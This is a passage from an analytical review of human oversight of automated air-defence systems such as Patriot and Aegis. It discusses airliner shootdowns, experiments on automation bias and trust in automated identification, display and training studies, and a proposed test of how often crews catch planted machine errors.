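The catalogue covers 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range weapons for last-ditch defence, 11 that defend a wider area, including Patriot, and six designed to stop ballistic missiles, including Aegis. Bode and Watts chose them to represent all three types, the main producing countries and the period from the 1970s onwards. They deliberately included systems that others had called unproblematic and three that had shot down airliners, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often air defences fail.

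Bode and Watts described each system's history, users, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could find the data, they added two rough indicators of how much room is left for human control. These are the time the system needs in automatic mode to go from detecting a target to engaging it, and the number of targets it can track or engage at once. They did not code the systems by fixed rules, unlike Heather Roff, who had earlier recorded which of 18 autonomous capabilities each of 284 weapons had.

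Five of the short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, have reported times of about six seconds. Russia's S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. These figures measure the machine's speed, and the crew may have longer to decide. The crew of the Vincennes watched an airliner for several minutes before firing. The two times are nearly the same only when a target first appears at close range, and an operator could then hardly examine it and abort the shot in six seconds.

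The descriptions come from public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, government fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press. A company selling a missile system has reason to exaggerate its speed and automation. Bode and Watts acknowledge this and call their entries indicative. They also point out that rules of engagement, which are mostly secret, may stop crews from using the automatic functions that manufacturers advertise.

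The catalogue is good evidence that automatic engagement is old, widespread and widely exported. It is much weaker evidence that human control has declined, because it does not record what crews did before and after each upgrade. One upgrade may even have strengthened human control. The maker of Crotale, a French short-range system, says a new infrared camera lets operators see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which the radar could not show them. If that is true, the camera gave crews a way to check a track independently of the radar.

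### Two airliners, in Ukraine and Iran

To show what happens at the console, Bode and Watts examine the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and two later disasters.

On 17 July 2014, a missile from a Soviet-designed Buk system shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. International investigators found that the launcher had come from Russia and fired from territory that pro-Russian separatists controlled. A Buk battery normally includes a radar vehicle and a command vehicle, but this launcher appears to have operated alone. Its crew probably had no link to civil air traffic control and could see little more than a target at a certain height. Some specialists think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport.

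On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1, a Russian short-range system, at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier Iran had attacked two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence network had told crews that cruise missiles were on their way. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. He tried to get permission to fire but could not reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide.

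Bode and Watts treat both cases as examples of automation leaving people unable to judge. But nobody has established which mode either system was in, or that its software misidentified the airliner. They note that an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the Tor-M1's software would not have confused the two, which suggests manual operation. If so, the operator made the mistake. They also list Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as a similar case, although a Soviet fighter pilot shot it down in 1983.

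Isolation explains these two disasters better. Both crews, like the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, lacked information that would have identified the aircraft. A gun crew with no computer could have made the same mistake. Automation may have made things worse by letting a small, isolated crew fire at a distant aircraft it could not identify.

### Is human control only a formality?

According to Bode and Watts, people control a weapon in a meaningful sense only if they understand how it selects targets, know what is happening around them, and can question its choices. They argue that complex software makes target selection harder to understand, passive monitoring makes operators less aware of the situation, and lack of time makes it harder to question the system's choices. The operator's approval then becomes a formality. When many states run their systems this way for decades,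 this comes to seem normal. As an example, they cite an American law from 1987, which bars ballistic missile defences from firing without an "affirmative human decision". Nobody has defined the phrase, and Hawley thinks the law has had little effect.

Bode and Watts also argue that under time pressure there is little difference between approving a shot and having a few seconds to veto it. This goes too far, because if the operator freezes, a system that needs approval does not fire, while one that allows only a veto does. Patriot officers also exercised real control when they held fire on a friendly F/A-18 in April 2003, as did others who held fire on 15 apparent missiles the next day. Bode and Watts mostly limit their claim to "specific targeting decisions", and in that form it is convincing for engagements that last only seconds.

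More human control can be dangerous in those same engagements. Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that whether a person improves a weapon's performance is a question of fact. If a ship's defences work better without someone approving each shot, safety cannot be the reason for keeping that person. She gives no data, but the timing of these engagements makes her point plausible. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional attack in which supersonic missiles hit an American destroyer whose crew had set Aegis to wait for permission.

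If a missile flies 5 metres above the water at about a kilometre a second, the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar 15 metres above the water until it is about 25 kilometres away. The crew then has about 25 seconds to respond. If the crew takes five seconds to approve each shot, approving one shot at each missile in a salvo of six takes 30 seconds, which is longer than it has.

Hawley similarly warns against trusting Patriot too little. Bode and Watts quote his remark that, after the 2003 accidents, the Air Force's insistence on authorising every shot "took Patriot out of the fight". They accept that too little trust also causes problems, but the treaty they want would not define how much checking is too much.

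Supervision can be useful even when it is too slow to prevent the first mistake. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the argument that unsupervised weapons would be nothing new because Aegis already has an automatic mode. To match an unsupervised weapon, he says, a crew would have to switch the ship to full Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and get off. Without a crew aboard to turn the system off after one bad shot, it could keep repeating the error.

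Davidovic agrees with Bode and Watts that human control can be an illusion, but she thinks this can happen even when operators have plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. She imagines testers who distrust a correct identification whenever something resembling a school bus appears beside the target. If the developers remove that detail from the screen, the testers accept the machine's identification more often and make fewer mistakes, but their agreement is no longer much of a check. For an air-defence crew, a detail removed because it misled operators in testing might be the one that would expose a wrong label in combat.

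She also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and describing in advance a class of targets for the machine to attack, if the information is equally good. This condition may often hold for ballistic missiles, because an operator can add little to what the radar measures. It often fails for aircraft. A crew writing a doctrine statement before deployment cannot know that a particular jet's transponder will break, while an operator on watch may hear its pilot on the radio.

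## Experiments on when people accept or override an automated identification

An operator who hears a pilot on the radio has a reason to reject a wrong automated identification, but nobody has published how often crews act on such reasons. In a laboratory, experimenters decide when the machine is wrong, so they can count how often people accept incorrect identifications and how often they reject correct ones.

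### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Like the cadets, these people were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

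Participants told friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit, then classified ten more in seven or ten seconds each. After most answers they received a second opinion and could change their minds. The researchers varied at random whether the opinion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Every version of the adviser was therefore right about half the time.

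The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice. Cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. But these percentages include the rounds in which the AI was right, about half the total, when it could not have misled anyone. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

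It would be a mistake to read the cadets' 8% as a catch rate of 92%. A participant who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no right answer to abandon, so the 8% leaves those errors out. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If they did equally well in the easier rounds before seeing the advice, then

catch rate ≈ share right before the advice − share misled by it

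cadets: 77% − 8% = 69%

public: 52% − 18% = 34%

These figures are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. They suggest that the cadets' advantage came mostly from identifying aircraft better, and less from resisting the AI.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds with AI advice. Neither figure is a usable measure of disuse. The researchers counted a rejection whenever someone did not switch to the AI's correct answer, which seems to include people who had already given that answer. Since the AI was right in about half the rounds, 44% of all rounds is nearly 90% of the rounds with correct advice. It is implausible that people who could identify most of the aircraft unaided rejected correct advice that often. For the same reason, the study does not support its claim that people reject good advice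 more often than they accept bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain why the AI misled cadets less often, but they do not claim to have proved it. Cadets scored much higher on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, but that index did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the part of the explanation about AI. The two groups also took part three years apart, and only one was entirely from an American academy. A comparison with students at an American civilian university in the same year would be more informative.

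In the questionnaires, cadets and the public reported similar trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the AI misled the public more than twice as often.

Cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was not. Among the public, the two rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's tables give overall rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact rates. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets relied on it more because of its description rather than its performance.

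It was sensible to believe the claim, since there was no record to check it against. Patriot crews in 2003 were in much the same position when the Army taught them to trust the system. Officers who base their trust in a machine on what their institution says about it will be well calibrated only if the institution is right.

### What a little knowledge of AI does

The public's answers came from an earlier, larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it most, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

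The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after receiving AI advice.

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI tools) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

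The rise is better established than the fall. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the combined 0-to-1 scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The estimates for the highest scores therefore depend on few people and on the shape of the fitted curve.

Changing an answer is also a measure of reliance, and reliance is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence on whether reliance was mistaken. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. Someone who is right half the time and changes answers at random would correct a mistake in half of those changes. The participants with more background in AI therefore seem to have been better at judging when to defer.

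Participants who were less skilled at the task were also more likely to follow the AI. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers on its advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. People deferred about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where one of the three features was hidden. Most participants had little skill, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of five. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser that might be better, so some of what looks like automation bias in this experiment may be reasonable.

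It would be a stretch to apply the curve directly to missile crews, because general knowledge of AI, such as knowing that machine learning is a type of AI, would not tell a Patriot operator that a descending jet can meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Still, the curve fits Patriot soldiers' reports to Drzymala and colleagues that certification had left them without an understanding of how the system behaves in unusual conditions. If knowledge of a particular system works the same way, a crew fresh from a short course may rely on it more than a crew with no course, and might need years on the console before their reliance falls to the right level. Nobody has tested this with Patriot operators.

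### Consent, accuracy and the operator's workload

A small experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School came closer to comparing Patriot's two engagement modes. Walliser (2011), in *Trust in automated systems the effect of automation level on trust calibration*, divided 30 people into three groups, each with a different level of automation. The participants controlled the camera of a simulated drone and identified friendly and enemy people on the ground, with help from an automated identification system. Their trust matched the system's accuracy better when the system needed a person's approval to act, and also when the system was less accurate.

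The finding on consent favours semi-automatic mode and counts against Hawley's suspicion that approving a computer's decisions becomes "perfunctory participation". But Walliser's participants could see the people they were identifying. A Patriot operator who sees only an icon has less to consider before consenting, so Hawley could still be right about the Patriot cabin. The experiment had only about ten people in each group, so it can't settle the question even for drones.

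There are two possible reasons why a less accurate system would produce better calibration. People may learn more about a system when they see it make more mistakes. Or they may place a middling level of trust in every system without noticing how accurate it is, in which case the better calibration would be a coincidence. For example, someone who trusts every aid at 75% is off by five points with an aid that is right 70% of the time, and by 20 points with one that is right 95% of the time.

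An Army experiment gives some support to the second explanation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators with an average of about 2,190 flight hours handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once: monitoring gauges, answering the radio, tracking a target and managing fuel-like resources. They could hand any of the tasks to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation met its targets 70% of the time in two five-minute trials and 90% in the other two.

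The aviators used the automation about equally in both conditions. Their answers to two trust questionnaires, one given before the trials and the other after each trial, did not predict how long they left it on. The type of task made a large difference. Aviators switched on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about 25 of 68 for each of the other two tasks. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

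Ranes and colleagues tested too few people (17) to rule out a moderate effect of reliability or trust, and five minutes gave participants little time to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* reports the link that Ranes and colleagues did not find. In that study, 32 people supervised a swarm of drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. Changing the reliability of the recommendations changed participants' trust, and the change in trust partly accounted for how much they relied on the swarm.

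Workload may explain why the two results differ. The swarm's supervisors judged recommendations, while the aviators handled four tasks at once. The thesis *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* found that a heavier load weakened the link between trusting automation and using it. If that holds for missile crews, a survey taken in barracks could measure a crew's trust accurately and still fail to predict what the crew will do when it has a minute to decide.

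Asking people how much they trust an automated aid can also change how much they rely on it. In *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance* (Torner, 2023), 118 people identified drones in pictures with the help of an automated aid. Torner varied how often they had to rate their trust in it. People who gave ratings during the task relied on the aid more and afterwards reported trusting it more. They did not take longer to respond, so there is no sign that the ratings made them check more carefully.

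Torner concludes that such ratings are a poor research tool but might be useful for adjusting reliance. Because the ratings increased reliance, they would help only operators who rely on a system too little. A commander who asked a Patriot crew for such ratings on every watch to guard against overtrust might make it worse.

Laboratory participants do not always defer too much. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people doing an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and found that they often disregarded both. Expertise may help people judge machines individually. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, an unreliable drone can lower trust in a whole swarm, but experienced fighter pilots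 could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones. The pilots, who had presumably seen the drones perform, showed the machine-specific trust that a Patriot operator needs.

### Why steady performance lowers people's guard

The experimental evidence for complacency began with *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target on track and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The automation missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

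For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the rest, the share alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant automation were much worse at catching its failures than those with the alternating automation.

In another condition, participants watched the gauges without also having to fly. They caught failures very well, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant. People with several tasks apparently shift their attention away from whatever has been behaving predictably. An Aegis team fighting boats and aircraft at once also has several tasks, as does a Patriot operator handling a queue of targets and a radio.

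Later research supports part of this result. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Parasuraman and colleagues had also included constantly poor automation, which the review's wording does not cover, so it is less certain that a steadily mediocre system makes people less vigilant too. The finding about high accuracy matters more for air defence, because a crew that never learns when a label was wrong will experience the system as constantly accurate, whatever its real error rate.

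In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people in a simulated air traffic control task had an aid that highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict, and a second, more advanced aid. When the advanced aid failed, working highlighting could help them notice. They did worse at detecting the failure when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had relied on it to choose where to look. Patriot's ranked queue and Aegis's drop-track doctrine also influence where operators look, so an error in either could keep them from noticing a wrong identification.

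People find it hard to notice when a system has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that started 75% or 90% reliable and then, without warning, lost 0%, 5% or 10% of its reliability. The researchers tracked whether people had reported a change after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 cases.

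A small drop in an aid's accuracy is hard to detect. An aid that slips from 90% to 85% accuracy makes about 15 errors in 100 cases instead of 10, but an aid that is still 90% accurate will make 15 or more about 7% of the time. Even someone who counted every error would be unsure after 100 cases whether the aid had become less accurate. The Gettysburg's watch team had to notice a fault in the ship's IFF with far fewer than 100 replies that it could check against the truth.

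### Would real crews do better or worse?

Missile crews would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the cadets' estimated 69%. Each person in the aircraft experiments received four or five wrong recommendations in about 12 minutes. A missile crew may see wrong labels far less often, and people miss more errors when errors are rare.

The aircraft experiments also had no default answer. After seeing the advice, participants had to choose between friend and enemy again, even if they wanted to keep their first answer. In Patriot's automatic mode, the system acts on its own identification and fires unless the operator intervenes. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has not prompted them. The 1993 experiment did test them, but with gauges instead of aircraft.

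Participants could check the easier pictures for themselves. The harder ones, with a feature missing, were more like a Patriot display, where the operator may not see the evidence behind a label. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias because nobody could verify the advice. That was reasonable, but it leaves no measure of how often participants caught wrong advice in the conditions closest to those of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

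Real crews might do better than the participants in these experiments because they know the equipment better and have far more reason to be careful. The cadets were volunteers earning bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade. A participant who wrongly called an aircraft friendly lost nothing, while a Patriot officer who makes the same mistake with an anti-radiation missile may lose the battery. Such high stakes could make the officer check more carefully or fire sooner, and none of these experiments can show which.

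The cadets were just under 23 on average and about to become second lieutenants, so they were close in age and rank to the officer who decided to fire at the Tornado. This makes their inexperience less of an obstacle to applying the study. Unlike the cadets, the officer had a crew around him, a missile apparently heading for his radar and instructions to trust the system.

### Where the experiments and the accidents agree

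Cadets in the study changed their answers about equally often for the AI and the human analyst, in 6.5% and 6.1% of rounds. On the Vincennes, Captain Rogers had accurate data from Aegis but acted on what his sailors told him about it. A wrong report can evidently mislead people whether it comes from a person or a machine. Researchers who study "automation bias" without including human advisers could therefore mistake an ordinary tendency to believe what one is told for a particular trust in machines.

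Workload also had a similar effect across the experiments. The aviators accepted more prompts when they were busier, and the 1993 participants missed failures only when they had other work to do. Similarly, in 2003 Alpha Battery had time to check a track's speed and held fire, while Echo Battery had only seconds and fired.

The ghost tracks fit the 1993 experiment less well. Its findings imply that crews who had seen so many false missiles should have been alert to another one, yet Echo Battery fired on a ghost that looked unlike the others. Staying alert was enough to catch failures in the laboratory because participants already knew how to recognise them, but it is not enough for an operator who doesn't know what the next failure will look like.

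The experiments also did not reproduce the kind of error that triggered that launch. The computer only recorded participants' answers, so their actions could not have unintended effects on the system, as the tactical director's order to ready the launchers did. A crew could have made that mistake even if its trust in the system's labels had been perfectly calibrated.

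## Tests of displays and training, and how to judge an interface

The tactical director who readied the launchers in 2003 needed a display that showed what his order would do, and practice at checking it before he gave the order. Researchers for the Navy and the Army have tested changes to displays and training. Some changes helped officers notice threats sooner, but none of these trials measured how often crews caught a wrong identification. An evaluator would have to measure that rate directly to find out whether an interface supports good oversight.

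### The display the Navy built after the Vincennes

Researchers in the Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, set up after the Vincennes shootdown, began by watching experienced officers work through simulated air-defence problems with the displays then in use. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, list the mistakes they saw. Officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept to their first view of a threat whatever new information arrived. Other experienced crews could evidently make the same mistake as the Vincennes crew, who reported that a climbing aircraft was descending.

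The researchers then designed a display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. They decided that it should not filter the data or make decisions, only rearrange what the ship's systems already knew. These were its main parts:

| Part of the display | What it showed | Problem it was meant to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Track profile | A graph of the track's altitude and distance, with a replay of its path | Officers forgot what an aircraft had been doing |
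| Track summary | Speed, altitude, IFF and other data, with an arrow for climbing, level or descending | Officers had to work out the trend from successive numbers |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current threat assessment, missing information, and assumptions | Officers held on to a first impression |
| Response manager | Planned actions, the distances at which to take them, and which ones the crew had taken | Officers lost track of their own actions |

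Eight expert teams tested an earlier, similar version of the display in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with the new display beside its usual screens and two with the usual screens alone. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft appearing in a short time.

At set moments, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, though not at the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they needed fewer voice messages to exchange basic data. The officers were looking at the new display in 66% of the researchers' checks.

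These results concern threats that officers might have missed. They do not show whether the display would have prevented an attack on an airliner, because Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams attacked friendly or neutral aircraft. Officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid such attacks, but that was their opinion. A display that helps officers act sooner against real threats could also make them quicker to act against aircraft that only look threatening.

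The display made no difference to how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated with radar. Some of the experts argued that holding back could show good judgement, since both actions can provoke the other side. They may be right, but if either more or fewer warnings can count as success, the number of warnings is poor evidence of whether the display helped. The researchers also lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately, so the study can't show how much the altitude history contributed.

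### How a list of options changed officers' orders

The response manager had an effect that its designers might have missed if they had only asked officers for their opinions. In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool* (St. John, 1998), 16 Navy officers viewed printed snapshots of air-defence situations for up to 15 seconds each. All 16 knew Aegis, and eight had served as commanding officers or tactical action officers. Each snapshot listed possible responses, but officers could give any order or none.

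St. John varied the list and kept everything else in the snapshot the same. One version always showed the full range of responses, from monitoring an aircraft to preparing to engage it. Another showed only the responses that suited the aircraft's label, so an "assumed commercial" aircraft came with five mild options. A third showed the full range but used colour to mark the more suitable responses.

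The officers tended to choose their orders for assumed commercial aircraft from the list they saw, so they took stronger measures against the same aircraft when the list showed the full range. Colour coding did not prevent this, and experienced officers were as susceptible as the others. For assumed enemy aircraft, the lists made no detectable difference.

The officers also rated how threatening each aircraft was, and these ratings did not follow the lists. The display had changed the officers' actions but not their beliefs, so an evaluator who relied on questionnaires about threat or trust would have missed the effect.

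St. John scored how aggressive the orders were but did not score whether they were right. A short list of mild options protects a correctly labelled airliner. If an attacker is mislabelled as an airliner, the same list could steer the crew away from defending the ship. Testing the lists with both correct and incorrect labels would show whether the protection is worth that risk.

The Navy next planned to test its display in combination with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) described a trial with 16 six-person teams. Eight would use an ordinary simulator, and the other eight would also have the display and about five and a half hours of training in decision-making and teamwork. If the second group did better, the comparison would not show whether the display or the training was responsible. Five other teams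 had used the display without training, but mainly to help the researchers refine their procedure.

Johnston and colleagues also reported that it had been hard to get observers to agree on how well a team had performed. Only four teams had finished when they wrote, and the final results do not appear to be public. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher later proposed display guidelines based on studies of how Navy officers assess threats. Such guidelines are a reasonable starting point for a design, but they still need testing.

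### What soldiers and engineers wanted to see

The Army took a different approach for THAAD, a system designed to intercept ballistic missiles above Patriot's reach. Markert, Knapp and Reynolds (1996), in *Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense*, asked soldiers and the company's design engineers which data should be most prominent. Participants had a printed version of the engagement queue, which listed ten items, and 20 seconds to circle the three they would consult first and cross out the three they needed least.

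Soldiers and engineers disagreed about which information was critical. At least 60% of the engineers considered "time to last launch", the time left in which a shot is still possible, critical in both of the situations they were given. When the situation involved new intelligence about an enemy missile, soldiers ranked time to last launch among the less important items. They gave priority to the type of missile, how threatening it was and what it was going to hit. No item was critical to the soldiers in both situations, so no fixed layout would have suited them in both.

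The study is good evidence that designers should not choose a layout by their own judgement. It does not show that crews would make better decisions with the soldiers' layout, because nobody tested either layout in a simulated battle. The plan to move unpopular items to a later page or behind a mouse click is also risky, because people asked what they usually need may leave out an item that matters only when the machine is wrong.

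### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Twenty years later the Army Research Institute tried to improve what Patriot crews practise. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes five computer lessons for new operators. The lessons use an invented war in the south-eastern United States and need no classified information. A soldier sees a series of still radar pictures, chooses or ranks possible actions, and marks the facts behind the choice. The program compares the answers with those that a panel of experienced Patriot specialists had agreed on.

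The early lessons explain the specialists' reasoning after each problem or section. In the harder lessons, soldiers see the consequences of a poor choice and have to work out what went wrong. This is closer to the judgement the Army board of inquiry wanted after 2003 than the drills it criticised were.

Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried the trainer in a single session, spending a little over two hours on the lessons. Their average scores in the five lessons were, in order, 76%, 64%, 53%, 42% and 48%. Because the lessons became harder, whether the soldiers were learning cannot be judged from these scores.

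The evidence for improvement comes from the soldiers' own ratings. At the end of the session, they rated their skills in 11 areas on a scale from 0 to 7, both as they had been before the training and as they were now. All 11 averages rose, and Graves and colleagues counted six of the increases as statistically significant. The average for setting work priorities, for example, rose from 3.9 to 4.9. The average for dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the skill closest to catching the machine's errors, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, but that increase was not among the six.

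Even the six are weak evidence. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent two hours on a course may expect to have improved. Testing 11 areas also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.05 / 11, or about 0.0045, but the smallest in the study was 0.009. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the trainer improved decisions in real operations.

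The trainer also leaves out the work of finding data. It puts all the data about a problem on one page, while a Patriot operator has to find them with switches and tabs. No tactical control officers took part, although they usually decide whether to fire. Because the score measures agreement with specialists, a soldier who spotted something the specialists had overlooked would lose marks. Some soldiers disputed the specialists' answers, which might be useful in a classroom but makes the score harder to interpret.

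### Proposals, and the Army's newer command system

In interviews for the 2019 study, Drzymala and colleagues also asked Patriot soldiers which single skill would most improve supervision of the system. Of the 31 answers, eight concerned knowing how the system works and seven concerned critical or adaptive thinking. Another six concerned learning and remembering, because soldiers had so much technical material to keep up with and wanted to know where to find things in the manuals.

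The researchers proposed seven training interventions to build six skills: crew teamwork, decision-making, interpretation, situational awareness, system operation, and vigilance. The proposals are sensibly based on what soldiers reported, but the interviews did not test whether any of them works. A unit that adopted all seven at once would also have the Navy's problem of not knowing which had helped.

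Drzymala and colleagues were interested in the Army's next generation of air defence, the Integrated Battle Command System, which is meant to connect Patriot with other radars and launchers so that crews can work from a shared air picture. The researchers watched three days of operational testing of the new system, but their interviews and rankings concerned Patriot. These results therefore cannot show how often crews catch errors on the new system.

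A shared picture could help an isolated crew like the one that shot down the Tornado. It could also spread one radar's mistake to every screen, as when several Patriot batteries in 2003 seemed to confirm the same false missile. A test of the new system should therefore include an error that spreads from one radar to the whole network, and should record whether crews treat the copies as independent reports.

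### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version was still current in spring 2026. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires training that teaches operators and commanders what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

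These requirements address the right problems, but they do not set a minimum share of errors that crews must catch. An officer could understand every symbol on a Patriot screen and still not realise that readying a launcher would fire a missile. To judge whether an interface is understandable, evaluators therefore have to look at what operators do with it when something is wrong.

A 2026 proposal to Congress would shift some of this checking to before purchase. A supplier of military AI would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability to win a contract. A standard document would list the system's known failures and the uses it was not certified for. The proposal would also guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exemptions for defensive systems that must respond faster.

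The exemption would probably cover many engagements by Aegis and Patriot, and the proposal is aimed mainly at machine learning rather than the fixed rules these systems have long used. Certification still suits both systems, because the Army found it hard to correct Patriot's faults once units depended on the system. But the proposal doesn't specify how a supplier would demonstrate oversight, and five seconds helps only if the screen shows something in that time that would change the operator's mind.

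### A test that an evaluator could run

The evaluator first builds scenarios from realistic air traffic and knows what every object is. The evaluator then adds a few machine errors, such as a ghost track, a friendly jet labelled as a missile, or a real aircraft that disappears from the display. Some scenarios also include equipment faults, such as delayed IFF replies or a lost data link. Most of the machine's outputs must stay correct, or crews will learn to distrust all of them.

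For each planted error, the evaluator notes whether the evidence against it was on the main screen, available only by pressing a button, held by someone outside the room, or nowhere. If crews catch errors when the evidence is on the main screen but miss them when they have to press a button to see it, the display needs to be improved. If they look at the evidence and still accept the error, they probably need better training. When the crew has no way to get the evidence, as at Dhahran in 1991, the evaluator attributes the miss to the equipment, not the crew.

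| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | The share of planted errors that the crew corrects while it can still prevent the harm |
| Correct outputs overridden | The share of correct outputs that the crew rejects, or delays until they are useless |
| Time to intervene | The time from the first available evidence of an error to the action that corrects it |
| Knowledge of the mode | Pause the scenario and ask what would happen if the crew gave a particular order now |
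| Knowledge of the aids | In the same pause, ask which aids are working and what a missing IFF reply means at the moment |
| Trust | After the scenario, ask how many of 100 such labels would be right |

The first two rows are the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate. Observers need less judgement to score these than to rate teamwork, because the evaluator knows the correct answers. The pauses should come at random times so that they do not warn the crew of an error.

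It is better to ask operators what the system will do in its current mode than to ask them to name the mode. A tactical director who correctly answers "automatic" might still give the wrong answer to "What happens if you bring the launchers to ready now?"

Evaluators should wait until the scenario is over to ask about trust, because Torner found that people who rated their trust during a task relied on the automation more. They should then compare the answers with the machine's actual reliability in each type of situation, since a single average can hide dangerous overtrust in one of them. For example, a crew might think that 90 of 100 "hostile" labels are right, whether or not IFF is working. If the true figures are 95 with working IFF and 50 without it, the crew's estimate is five points too low with IFF and 40 points too high without it.

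The same crew should take the test again after several months of ordinary duty, with new scenarios and no warning of which errors to expect. This would show whether its trust had risen while nothing seemed to go wrong. Between the two tests, some crews could practise with planted errors while others kept to their usual training. The evaluator would need to record who had left each crew, since turnover could look like fading skill.

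The idea of such testing dates back at least to the early 1990s, when Hawley planned a desktop simulator that would have let researchers choose which measures of operator performance to record. But testing alone may change little, as Patriot's evaluators found in 2006. Whoever orders the test should decide in advance who must respond to a poor result and what result would stop the system from entering service.

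### One design choice: showing the health of IFF

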